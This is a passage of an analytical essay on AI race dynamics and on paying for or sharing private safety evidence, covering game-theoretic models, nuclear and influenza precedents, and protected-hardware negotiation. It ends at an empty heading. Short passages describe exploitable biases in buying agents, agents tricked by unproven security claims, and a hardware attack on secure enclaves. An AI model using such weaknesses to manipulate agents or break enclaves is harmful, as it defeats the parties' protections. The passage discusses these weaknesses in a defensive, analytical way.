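Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparations, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

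Suppose that a month of racing raises a firm's own profits by 2 per cent and lowers its rival's by 1 per cent. Call these rates α and β, and set g at one half. If both firms slow from racing to the speed of the threshold, each gives up

(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per cent

of profit growth a month, because the rival's slowdown makes up for part of its own. A firm that slows alone gives up

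(1 − g)α = 0.5 × 2 = 1 per cent

These two numbers divide the model into three regions. To keep the example simple, suppose the monthly risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold.

- **Racing only** (risk below 0.5 per cent a month). Even a joint slowdown costs more than the danger it avoids, so neither firm will stay at the safe speed.
- **Mixed** (0.5 to 1 per cent). Both firms prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to do it alone. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria.
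- **Pacing only** (above 1 per cent). Slowing down pays even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

If the risk grows with distance above the threshold, the same limits apply to the constant risk that would make racing just as valuable as it is under the growing risk. Faster progress on safety lowers both limits. When g is 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, so a monthly risk of 0.6 per cent moves from the mixed region to the pacing region.

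Pacing does not guarantee safety from every starting point. Two tied firms just above the threshold pause until the threshold catches up, then advance with it. If one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up while the leader either waits or races a little further before waiting. If the threshold is very far behind, the leader would lose so much by waiting that it races on, even under the pacing strategy. Firms that could have kept to a safe speed early on may therefore be too far past the threshold to do so later.

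### Why a delay makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when they are deployed, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the agreement can race undetected during that lag and gain a lasting lead before its rival reacts.

In the example, suppose the monthly risk is 0.6 per cent and firms discount future profits at 3 per cent a month. Continued pacing is worth 40 months of current profit. Cheating is worth about 39 months if the rival notices after three months, and 40.5 if it takes a year. The longest lag that still allows restraint rises quickly with the danger:

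| Monthly risk above the threshold | Region without a lag | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Racing only | None |
| 0.6% | Mixed | About 9 months |
| 0.75% | Mixed | About 27 months |
| 0.9% | Mixed | About 61 months |
| Above 1% | Pacing only | Any |

The figures in months depend on invented rates, but the pattern comes from the model. Transparency affects the outcome only at intermediate risk, where it makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two firms that expect each other to race will still race, whatever the length of the lag. The model also assumes that an AI system creates no danger before it is deployed. Someone could steal or misuse the system before then, so a lag may be worse than calculated here.

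Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to internal work, such as METR, could shorten the lag. METR's published estimate of Anthropic's pace shows that an evaluator can do this without exposing a company's methods.

### How both results can be true

Armstrong's model suggests that such an estimate could do harm, while Fudenberg and Koh's suggests that it could help. The models differ in how competitors can use the information. Armstrong's teams use it to judge how much safety they must give up to win. They cannot answer a rival's restraint with restraint of their own, or punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do both, so each can use information about its rival's speed to decide how to respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues say in their conclusion that information plays a different role where agreements are possible. Armstrong and colleagues also note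 that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The same fact about A can therefore have opposite effects on B. If B has no agreement with A and expects one final sprint, learning that A is barely ahead tempts B to cut corners. If they have agreed to keep to a safe speed, B can use the same fact to check whether A is complying. An exchange should get the parties to agree on restraint, or at least arrange a credible response to cheating, before it publishes anyone's position.

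Quick detection can still backfire. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops developing can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain level of capability. If each finds out slowly enough, then in some equilibria neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each finds out fairly quickly, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer to stop second.

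The difficulty grows if each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. At these levels, faster detection can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, because each loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. Modest improvements in monitoring may therefore do harm unless A and B agree to stop on the same date.

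### Technology in exchange for restraint

Under pacing, both firms slow down. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a bargain in which the leader keeps going and shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The bargain is self-enforcing, meaning that both sides keep to it out of self-interest, and it does not require perfect monitoring.

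Cash may not work as a substitute for sharing. Suppose B can mount a serious challenge as long as it is no more than 10 units of knowledge behind A. B is now 6 units behind, and A gains 2 units a year. If A pays B to stay out, the gap reaches 12 after three years. B can then no longer threaten to race, so A has no reason to keep paying. B can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Paying everything in advance doesn't help, because B could take the money and race anyway.

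If A instead gives B 2 units of less dangerous technology each year, the gap stays at 6. A has a continuing reason to share, because B can return to the race if A stops. In terms of the growth test for leads, this prevents a runaway advantage because A's lead stops growing, but B remains behind for as long as the deal lasts.

Stafford and Trager found that when the rewards of being first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. If B is 15 units behind in the example, A has little to fear and no reason to share. If B is 1 unit behind, it has nearly an even chance of winning, and A may be unwilling to give B anything worth as much as that chance. A designer should therefore look for this bargain while the laggard is close enough to be a credible threat but not nearly level with the leader.

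The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, yet only nine have it today. A state may leave the treaty on three months' notice, so it can still threaten to resume racing, as Stafford and Trager's bargain requires.

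The comparison has limits:

- **Other causes.** Alliances, sanctions and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged states. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil as capable states that chose not to race, but both ran nuclear programmes outside full international inspection before they joined the treaty in the 1990s.
- **Dual use.** India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Useful AI techniques may be even harder to separate from dangerous ones.
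- **Inspection.** Inspectors can weigh uranium and put seals on equipment. They cannot count copies of a training method, and a supplier cannot take one back.
- **The leader's own risks.** The bargain restrains B. If the main danger comes from A's most advanced system, removing the competition may let A take more care but does not make it do so.

Chips resemble nuclear material more closely than know-how does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's frontier AI rules and that states without certified rules lose the right to import advanced chips. A supplier can stop future deliveries, so it has more control over chips than over a method it has already shared. But a leader that controls the supply could use the scheme to keep others behind. A laggard could ask for a share of AI's benefits instead of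 the technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that some forms of benefit sharing also raise security concerns and suggests starting with low-risk ones.

### Showing that a lead will not be used

B may race because it fears what A would do after winning. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the US could show rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They aim to make a preventive attack on the US less likely, but such reassurance could also affect how hard rivals race. In Armstrong's model, it would lower enmity (e). With both capabilities known and μ at 1, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent.

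The obstacle is credibility, since a public promise works by attaching a penalty to breaking it. Suppose the US promises not to coerce a rival, and would lose 5 units of reputation by breaking that promise but gain 3 from the coercion. The promise is believable today, but it would not be if powerful AI raised the gain to 50. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A government's aims can also change with its personnel or as its power grows, so a sincere promise today is weak evidence of what the next administration will do.

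Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival. They propose, for example, using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. Rivals would still have to believe that the US had no unrestricted copy, which is hard to prove because copying is easy. Patell and Guest accept that credible restraint is difficult when everyone is certain that the US will gain overwhelming power. They think it is more feasible when rivals doubt that such power is possible, or that the US would want to use it. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

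### A matchmaker for laboratories

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a more speculative scheme, in which a voluntary intermediary pairs laboratories to share computing power, data and technical discoveries that don't directly conflict. Joint work brings dangerous systems closer, so the intermediary charges the laboratories a fee to match the added risk and spends it on alignment research. The fee works like a Pigouvian tax, which is set equal to the harm an activity does to others.

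Suppose A and B would gain 40 from working together, the matchmaker's fee is 6, and arranging the deal themselves would cost 10. Each gets (40 − 6) / 2 = 17 through the matchmaker and (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 without it, so they pay the fee. Once they know each other, arranging a second deal directly might cost only 2 and give each of them 19. The matchmaker has to deter this by excluding them from later matches, which works if they expect enough of those matches.

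The proposal has several weak points, some of which Kapelko analyses directly:

- **Safety money can speed up the race.** Much alignment research also makes models more capable. Above a critical degree of overlap, no number of matches lets safety catch up in time. In a stricter version of the calculation, any overlap at all makes a very large number of matches counterproductive.
- **More matches help slowly.** Even with no overlap, if safety research starts from a low base, doubling the flow of deals cuts the time needed to remove the incentive for reckless deployment by only about 29 per cent.
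- **A sudden breakthrough can arrive first.** The fund grows deal by deal, and nothing ties its growth to the timing of unexpected advances.
- **Laboratories may not need a matchmaker.** Kapelko assumes that direct cooperation is expensive. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already working together on safety in September 2026, although they had not announced that they were pooling computing power.

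Like the exchange of ideas in Stein's model, the scheme could give two leading laboratories a lasting advantage, because their fee would pay for safety research without helping the others catch up.

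## Pay for private information

If A loses something by sharing what it knows, the obvious remedy is to pay it. People already buy market forecasts, credit data and business news, so it might seem that C could simply buy A's test records. Four separate problems get in the way:

- **Inspection.** C cannot tell what A's records are worth until it has read them, and once it has read them it need not pay.
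- **Resale.** If C does pay, it can pass a copy to tester D, who then has no reason to pay A.
- **Rival buyers.** B would pay most for A's findings if no other developer had them.
- **Profitable ignorance.** A earns more while B doesn't know which methods work, so A may turn down any price that C can afford.

### Why buyers hesitate

Arrow (1962) gave the classic statement of the inspection problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. He wrote that information's "value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has acquired it for nothing.

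Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) give a simple model of this problem in *NDAI Agreements*. Suppose an inventor's idea is worth 8 with a backer's help and 4 without it. The backer can use anything the inventor reveals and pay nothing for it, so the inventor reveals nothing, and the extra 4 units of value are lost. A confidentiality contract helps only if the inventor can detect misuse and prove it, which is difficult when the backer can use the idea in secret.

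A buyer who cannot inspect information may offer the average value of similar information, as Arrow suggested, but that price drives away sellers with the most valuable information. Suppose A's evidence is equally likely to be worth 1, 5 or 9 to C, and only A knows which. Suppose A also loses two thirds of that value by handing the evidence over, because rivals may learn from it. If C offers the average, 5, A refuses to sell evidence worth 9, because it would lose 6. C foresees this and lowers its offer to 3, the average of 1 and 5. A would then lose about 3.3 by selling evidence worth 5, so it sells only evidence worth 1. The economist George Akerlof described the same process in the market for used cars in 1970.

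### How resale drives down the price

Suppose there is no inspection problem, and C and D both know that A's evidence is worth exactly 1 to each of them. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) analyzes this case. In its model, any two of the three institutions meet at random times and split the gain from a deal equally.

1. **If nobody can resell,** A charges each tester 1/2 and collects 1 in total.
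2. **If C already has a copy,** D can buy from A or from C. A seller who lets D walk away may lose the sale to the other, whereas D loses only a little time by waiting. The price falls to 1 / (2 + λ/r), where λ is how often each pair meets and r is the rate at which they discount the future. With one meeting a month and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, λ/r is 12 / 0.05 = 240, and D pays 1/242, or about 0.4 per cent of what the evidence is worth.
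3. **If nobody has bought yet,** C and D both know that the second buyer will pay almost nothing. Each would rather wait for the other, so A has to cut the first price almost to nothing as well.

A can do better by refusing to deal with D until C has bought. C then gains nothing by waiting and pays 1/2. But A can do this only once, because the price falls sharply as soon as C has a copy it can resell. With ten testers, A would collect 5 if none of them could resell and at most about 0.5 if they all could. If they could all resell and the evidence cost A 2 to produce, A would not produce it for sale.

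Cheap copies also do some good. Arrow pointed out that once information exists, it is best used when everyone can have it for no more than the cost of passing it on. Resale ruins A's price, but it also stops C from gaining an informational advantage over D from its purchase. The harm is that some evidence is never produced because nobody will pay for it. A developer like A already holds many test records because it needed them for its own decisions, so C only has to compensate A for what it loses by sharing them. If A would otherwise skip a test, the payment also has to cover the cost of running it.

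### Collecting payment before release

Ali and colleagues also found an equilibrium in which A recovers the full price without any contract against resale. With C and D as the only buyers, it works like this:

1. A accepts one payment in advance. Suppose D makes it.
2. A offers the evidence to C, which has not paid in advance. C has no cheaper copy to wait for, because A will sell to nobody else first, so C pays 1/2.
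3. A and C now compete to sell to D, which gets the evidence for almost nothing.

By paying in advance, D buys the right to come second. That right saves D about 1/2, so D will pay about that much for it, and A collects 1 in total. With ten testers, nine pay in advance and the tenth buys the evidence, so A again collects 5.

The arrangement is fragile for several reasons:

- **Every buyer must see who has paid.** A tester that doesn't know how many places remain cannot judge what a place is worth. Ali and colleagues suggest recording the payments on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly alter.
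- **One buyer must have no chance to pay in advance.** Places are valuable only because there is one too few. A public body that promised all ten testers equal treatment could not run the scheme.
- **The last buyer must be willing to resell.** The model leaves out rivalry between buyers. If the tenth buyer were a developer that wanted to keep the evidence from the other nine, A would again be the only seller, and the nine would have paid for nothing.
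- **Everyone must expect the scheme to work.** Under the same rules there are other equilibria in which nobody pays in advance.

The scheme also causes a delay, because A releases nothing until nine testers have paid. This matters more for safety evidence than for ordinary trade. If the evidence concerns a flaw that attackers could find themselves, software users are exposed while A collects the money.

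### Selling evidence in small parts

A seller can also reveal its evidence gradually. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2010), in *Selling Information*, found that this lets a seller recover a substantial share of the value even when it can prove what it knows only by revealing it and has no legal protection once it does. The published version (2016) adds that it can be best to give some of the evidence away first and sell the rest in small pieces. The seller still recovers only part of the value unless a third party helps.

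A free sample can be profitable, as an invented example shows. Several developers tell C that they have found a dangerous flaw, and one in three is right. An emergency repair costs C 5 and prevents 10 of damage if the flaw is real, so it is worthwhile only if C thinks the chance of a real flaw is above one half. C pays before each test, and the developer charges as much as the test is worth to C.

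A single conclusive test is worth 1.67 to C, because one time in three it leads to a repair with a net gain of 5. C pays that amount to every developer, including those whose supposed flaw turns out not to exist.

Now suppose the developer starts with a free partial test, which a real flaw always passes and a false one passes half the time. A pass raises the chance that the flaw is real from one third to one half. C would not have paid for this test, since a repair would still only break even. But C will now pay 2.5 for a conclusive test. A developer with a real flaw always gets that far. One with a false flaw gets there half the time, and so earns 1.25 on average. Splitting the paid test into smaller ones widens the gap:

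| How the developer sells | Earnings with a real flaw | Average earnings with a false flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One conclusive test | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Free test, then a conclusive one | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Free test, then two paid tests | 2.92 | 1.04 |
| Free test, then a great many tiny ones | 3.47 | 0.77 |
| Trusted mediator | 5.00 | 0 |

In every row, one developer with a real flaw and two with false ones collect a total of 5. Selling in parts shifts some of that money from developers without real evidence to those with it, which is what C should want. A mediator can shift all of it by holding C's 5, examining the evidence in private and releasing the money only if the flaw is real. But both sides must trust the mediator, and it must be competent to judge the evidence. An outside evaluator such as METR might qualify, and AI agents that inspect evidence and then forget it might one day do the same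 job.

Selling in parts takes time. In the example, splitting the conclusive test in two earns a developer with a real flaw an extra 0.42. If the additional test takes a month, and attackers have a 5 per cent chance of exploiting the flaw in that month, the delay adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in expected damage, which is more than the developer gains. Selling gradually therefore works better for evidence that stays useful for a long time, such as a method for detecting deception, than for an urgent warning.

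Selling information gradually can also make buyers pay more than they intended. In *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025) point out that Hörner and Skrzypacz's seller, before learning what its information is, expects the same revenue from gradual sale as from selling everything at once. They show that gradual sale raises expected revenue if buyer and seller start with different beliefs. In their example, a manager has a view on whether the firm's data are safe, is 90 per cent sure of it, and would pay only 0.1 to know for certain. The seller thinks the data are equally likely to be safe or vulnerable, and offers a free test of the firewall. If the manager is right, the test confirms it eight times in nine. Otherwise, including whenever the manager is wrong, the manager's confidence falls to 50 per cent and a full test becomes worth 0.5.

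The manager thinks there is a 1/5 chance of ending up in that position, so they expect to pay 0.1 on average. The seller puts the chance at 5/9 and expects the manager to pay 5/18, or about 0.28. If the seller is right, the manager will pay on average almost three times what they would have agreed to at the start. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez conclude that a regulator could sometimes protect buyers by banning free samples. C could protect itself more simply by agreeing on a limit to the total price before it accepts the first free sample.

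Instalments can also help a seller who doubts the buyer's honesty. In *A model of gradual information disclosure* (2021), a financial expert can use her information alone, though inefficiently, or share it with an investor who may betray her. She keeps the information if she has little trust in the investor, shares it all at once if she has a lot, and otherwise releases a little at a time and watches what happens. She can do better by committing to a deadline for releasing the rest, because a dishonest investor then has a reason to behave until the last instalment. A could do the same with B, starting with findings that would do little harm if B misused them.

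### When the buyers are rivals

Testers lose little when other testers learn the same thing, but developers may lose a great deal. *Information Sale and Competition*, by Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, models a large number of competing firms and a seller whose only business is selling a forecast of demand. The seller chooses which firms to sell to and can make the forecast less precise before selling it.

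As in the 1980s studies of rival firms, shared news about demand helps firms that compete on price and hurts those that compete on quantity. The seller therefore earns most from price competitors by giving every firm its best forecast. It does the same for quantity competitors if shared news hurts them only a little, but it starts to hold back once

b > 1 + (precision of the seller's forecast / precision of what each firm already knows)

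where b measures how strongly one firm's output reduces the gain to another from producing more. If the seller's forecast is twice as precise as the firms' own information, the threshold is 3. Above it, the seller can either exclude some firms or give all of them a poorer forecast, and the two strategies earn the same. Their formulas give:

| b | Share of firms served, at full precision | Precision offered, if all firms are served | Extra profit from holding back |
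|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | None |
| 5 | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 10 | 30% | 12.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 15% | 6% | 120% |

The seller gives stronger firms better information. In one simulation, firms with twice the production costs of their competitors got a forecast with 20 per cent of the full precision, while the low-cost firms got 91 per cent. When the costs differed by a factor of five, the low-cost firms got the complete forecast and the others got nothing. The seller's profit was about 20 per cent higher than when all firms had the same costs.

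A market for private information can create the advantage that an exchange is meant to prevent. The leading firm can gain the most from the information, so it pays the most, gets the best version and moves further ahead. In the growth test for leads, selling to the highest bidder raises r.

Leaks don't necessarily help the firms that don't get the forecast. If firms can guess part of the forecast by watching their competitors, they will pay less for it, and the seller makes it less precise in more cases. In a simulation with b at 2, where the seller would otherwise have sold everyone the full forecast, heavy leakage led it to offer only 8 per cent of the full precision.

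Real sellers of information offer different versions. Bimpikis and colleagues cite a market research firm that charged about $10,000 for a basic report on an industry and $100,000 to $500,000 for a detailed one. They also cite evidence that some data companies give US economic figures to exclusive subscribers seconds before anyone else. They acknowledge that rivalry is only one possible explanation, since a seller may also create a cheap version to charge eager buyers more for the good one.

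The model concerns demand forecasts, which are not dangerous information, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Evidence of a flaw in software that all developers use is closer to the price case, because B is safer if its competitors fix the flaw too. News about which research direction will succeed is closer to the quantity case, because B would like to be the only one that knows. A commercial seller could probably be trusted to share evidence of flaws widely, but it would have a motive to ration news about research directions. C should not leave the sale of such news to a market that has no rule against exclusive sales.

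A also competes with some of the buyers, unlike the seller in the model. Suppose preparing a set of test records costs A 2, and A loses another 4 if B learns their contents. A then needs at least 6 for an open sale, which no single tester would pay if each values the records at 1. If A sells only to testers, and the records have a one-in-four chance of leaking to B, A needs 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3. That is still too much for one tester, but ten could pay it together.

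### Common funds, prizes and subscriptions

There are several ways to pay A without holding an auction:

| Method | What it costs | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Members' contributions, and staff who can judge evidence | Non-members, unless the fund shares with them |
| Prize | The prize, plus the unpaid work of everyone who fails to win it | Institutions that cannot work for years without income |
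| Subscription | A regular fee, even when there is nothing useful to report | Institutions that cannot afford the fee |
| Payment in kind | Access, equipment, computing time or medicine | Institutions with nothing that the holder wants |

**A common fund** buys the evidence once for everyone. If ten testers each put in 0.3, they can pay A the 3 it needs, and each receives evidence worth 1. Resale no longer matters because they all have a copy, and A cannot sell one of them a better version. Arrow saw a strong case for central decisions when information is costly to pass on and buyers cannot judge it in advance.

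The fund can fail in two ways. First, a tester that stays out saves 0.3 and may still get a copy from a friendly member. The members could agree to buy only if all ten contribute, so that a tester that refuses also goes without the evidence, but then any one of them could block the purchase or haggle for a smaller share. Second, the fund may choose the wrong information to buy. Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021), in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*, warn that public funding makes it more pressing to decide who judges whether information is valuable, and that only a highly capable state can do this well. If the fund's staff wrongly reject A's evidence, all ten testers go without it, whereas ten separate buyers would probably not all make the same mistake.

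**A prize** avoids some of this difficulty by fixing the test of success in advance. C might offer a sum for the first method that detects a given kind of sabotage nine times out of ten. A prize works only for discoveries C can describe beforehand, so it would not have prompted A to disclose its unexpected finding about software flaws.

The payer may also change its mind after seeing the result. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a reward for a reliable way to find longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem with a marine clock. Stephenson and colleagues recount that officials repeatedly changed the conditions once he had revealed his invention. He waited decades for his full reward, and got it only after King George III intervened. C could avoid this by depositing the money with a third party and having someone other than the payer decide whether an entry meets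 the conditions.

**A subscription** provides ongoing reports for a fixed fee. It eases the inspection problem, because C can judge the next report by the last few and cancel if the reports get worse. For the same reason, A only has to include enough to keep C subscribing, and it may leave out its most valuable findings. Subscriptions are also easy to sell in the tiers that Bimpikis and colleagues describe. A contract can limit both problems if it lists the kinds of findings A must report and requires A to send every subscriber the same version at the same time.

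These methods can also pay for beliefs instead of evidence, but rewarding an honest forecast takes a scoring rule, not just a price.

### Indonesia's influenza samples

An institution with little money may still have something to trade. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 avian influenza virus to the World Health Organization, whose laboratories used them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. By 16 February that year, Indonesia had recorded 81 human cases and 63 deaths, more deaths than any other country, according to the American Society of International Law. The government feared that companies in rich countries would use its samples to make and perhaps patent vaccines, then sell them back at prices Indonesia could not afford. Elbe, who has studied the dispute, writes that some developing countries began to question sharing when they realised they would probably lose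 out on scarce supplies.

Indonesia asked for limits on how its H5N1 samples were used and a share of the benefits, rather than cash. According to The Jakarta Post (2008), recipients had to agree not to use the samples commercially, to share the benefits, and to sign a material transfer agreement, a contract that limits what a recipient may do with a sample. David Heymann, a senior WHO official, objected that Indonesia was endangering its own people, because vaccines made without its samples might not match its strains. He said it was also putting the rest of the world at risk, WATTAgNet's *Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples* reported.

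Both sides had a point. Indonesia had been giving away something valuable with no assurance of getting anything back. But it could put pressure on the other side only by withholding material that everyone needed, including Indonesians.

The WHO's member states passed a resolution on sharing viruses and vaccines on 23 May 2007 (Fidler 2008), but did not settle the terms until 2011. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that receives them signs a contract and chooses its contributions from a list. It can promise, for example, to donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces it, or to reserve that share for the WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the WHO's laboratory network also make yearly payments, meant to total half the network's running costs.

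The framework gives the countries that supply samples a claim on the benefits, and it spares them from negotiating each shipment separately. Its weaknesses would also matter in an exchange of AI evidence:

- **The payment comes late.** The vaccine promises fall due once a pandemic has begun, when every government wants the same doses and has reasons to stop exports.
- **The contract covers the material more firmly than the information.** It applies to physical samples, and a company that can work from a published genetic sequence may not need to sign. In the same way, a contract for access to A's model might not cover a written description of how A trained it.
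- **The scope is narrow.** The framework leaves out ordinary seasonal influenza and every other disease, so a country with samples of a different virus has to bargain afresh.

Some institutions that know little about frontier models have something to trade, as Indonesia did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, could offer developers details of the AI-assisted attacks reported to it in return for earlier access for British testers. A country with no testing institute could offer incident reports from its banks and hospitals in exchange for prompt warnings. A country with neither a testing institute nor incident reports to offer would still depend on a common fund or on what others publish.

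Members of an exchange should agree on such terms before anyone needs the information. Indonesia and the WHO argued over payment during an outbreak, when each month without the information added to the danger. Members could also promise to send urgent warnings at once and settle the payment afterwards at a rate fixed in advance.

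## Let a buyer inspect information without keeping it

Funds, prizes and subscriptions make it easier to pay A, but they don't remove the inspection problem, because C's staff cannot forget what they have read. C could instead send an AI agent to read the records, decide whether they are worth the price and report only that decision. If the agent declines to buy, the system that runs it erases everything the agent has read. A human expert could do the same reading under a confidentiality contract, but would still remember the contents in later jobs.

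### One purchase, step by step

Suppose C wants to know whether models that pass its tests can still hide their mistakes, and A has unpublished test records on the question.

1. C gives its agent the question and a budget of 10.
2. The agent posts the question where agents for A and other holders of information can see it.
3. A's agent searches A's records and offers the relevant ones in full, at a price of 6.
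4. C's agent reads them in a closed session and compares them with other offers.
5. If the agent accepts, A receives 6 and C receives the records. If it declines, the system erases the session and C pays nothing.
6. The agent may use what it has bought to ask a follow-up question, until it runs out of money or useful questions.

In an ordinary market for information, A would show only a title or a summary at step 3. Here A can show everything, provided that C's agent judges well and the erasure happens.

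### The Information Bazaar

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) simulated such a market, the Information Bazaar, in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*. Sellers offered passages from 725 research papers on language models. A language model wrote questions that particular passages could answer, and the researchers kept the best 110, so they knew of at least one passage worth buying for each question.

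Inspection led to better purchases. When agents could read the passages and not just the titles, Llama 2 and GPT-4 bought the right passage and nothing else about 18 and 17 per cent more often, respectively. For GPT-3.5 the gain was only about 5 per cent. The researchers then used Llama 2 to test whole answers, in a market where a passage cost about $10 on average. Answers improved as the budget rose from $10 towards $200, but without inspection they stopped improving once the agent had spent about $50. Inspection helped most at higher levels of spending. GPT-4 graded the answers, and on a sample of 50 it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

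The models of that time also had biases that a seller could exploit. Llama 2 tended to choose the last of three offers, while GPT-3.5 tended to pass over the first. Llama 2 also tended to avoid cheap passages, as if a low price meant low quality. GPT-3.5 would buy two rewordings of the same passage unless its instructions had it act out a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. Newer models may not have these biases, but C can easily check its own agent by shuffling the order and prices of the offers.

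The experiment's designers programmed the simulation to delete rejected passages, but A would have no assurance that C's agent would do the same if it ran on C's own computers.

### Negotiating inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. It can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running inside. Stephenson and colleagues propose holding the whole negotiation inside such an environment, which they call an NDAI agreement (from NDA, a non-disclosure agreement, and AI). The buyer's agent brings a maximum budget, and the seller's agent reveals the idea. The hardware releases the idea and the payment together if both agents accept a price, and deletes the session if either walks away or time runs out.

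In the model, the two agents split the gain from a deal equally. The inventor whose idea is worth 8 with a backer and 4 without one would therefore sell it for 6 instead of revealing nothing. The agents may make mistakes, but the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay, and the seller's agent can refuse an offer that is too low. In one calculation, the budget limit let the buyer tolerate errors 50% larger before expecting to lose money.

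Alternatively, A can use cryptography to prove that its evidence has some property without showing the evidence. Stephenson and colleagues point out that the buyer has to know which properties to ask about. A buyer who wants a forklift might accept proof that something lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, and then receive an elephant. The proof can also reveal the secret. During the Second World War, merely confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

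Protected hardware is not perfectly secure, so the scheme sets a limit on what it should hold. Suppose the parties split the secret among machines from several providers, so that k of them would have to conspire to read it. Each provider's break-in has a probability p of being noticed, and a conspirator loses F if anyone notices. Conspiracy doesn't pay as long as the secret's value is at most

k × F × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k

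If p is one half and F is 10, one provider can protect a secret worth 10, two can protect one worth 60, and three can protect one worth 210. A seller whose secret is worth more than the providers can protect would reveal only part of it.

Those figures assume that the providers are separate and that a trick missed on one machine might still be noticed on another. Attacks published in 2025 make this harder to assume. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers in about three minutes. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack and a similar one to the way the processors encrypt memory, which always gives the same result for the same data at the same address. Only a change to the processor would remove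 the weakness. If one company hosted all three machines and could use the same trick on each unnoticed, the limit in the example could fall from 210 back to 10.

Governing institutions have begun to try such hardware for testing models, but not yet for buying evidence. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic. The aim was to test a model without the tester revealing its questions or the developer revealing the model, but the pilot used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that later pilots did the same with confidential material. NIST, the US standards institute, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

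Agents must also recognise when they are safe, and *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) found that they often don't. Ten models played a seller's agent and answered a buyer's questions about an invention, over 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
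| It is not in protected hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in protected hardware, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is in protected hardware, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is supposedly in protected hardware, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check. A successful check had mixed effects. Disclosure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o revealed about 71 per cent less than it had after the bare claim. An agent that believes an unproven claim can be tricked into revealing information, while one that stays guarded after a genuine check loses the benefit of the hardware. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park found that AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under these protections. The simplest remedy is probably to have ordinary software, rather than the agent, verify the attestation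 and start the negotiation only if it is valid.

A and C would then have to trust the chipmaker, anyone with physical access to the machine, the program that controls the session, and their own agents.

### Forgetting as a commitment

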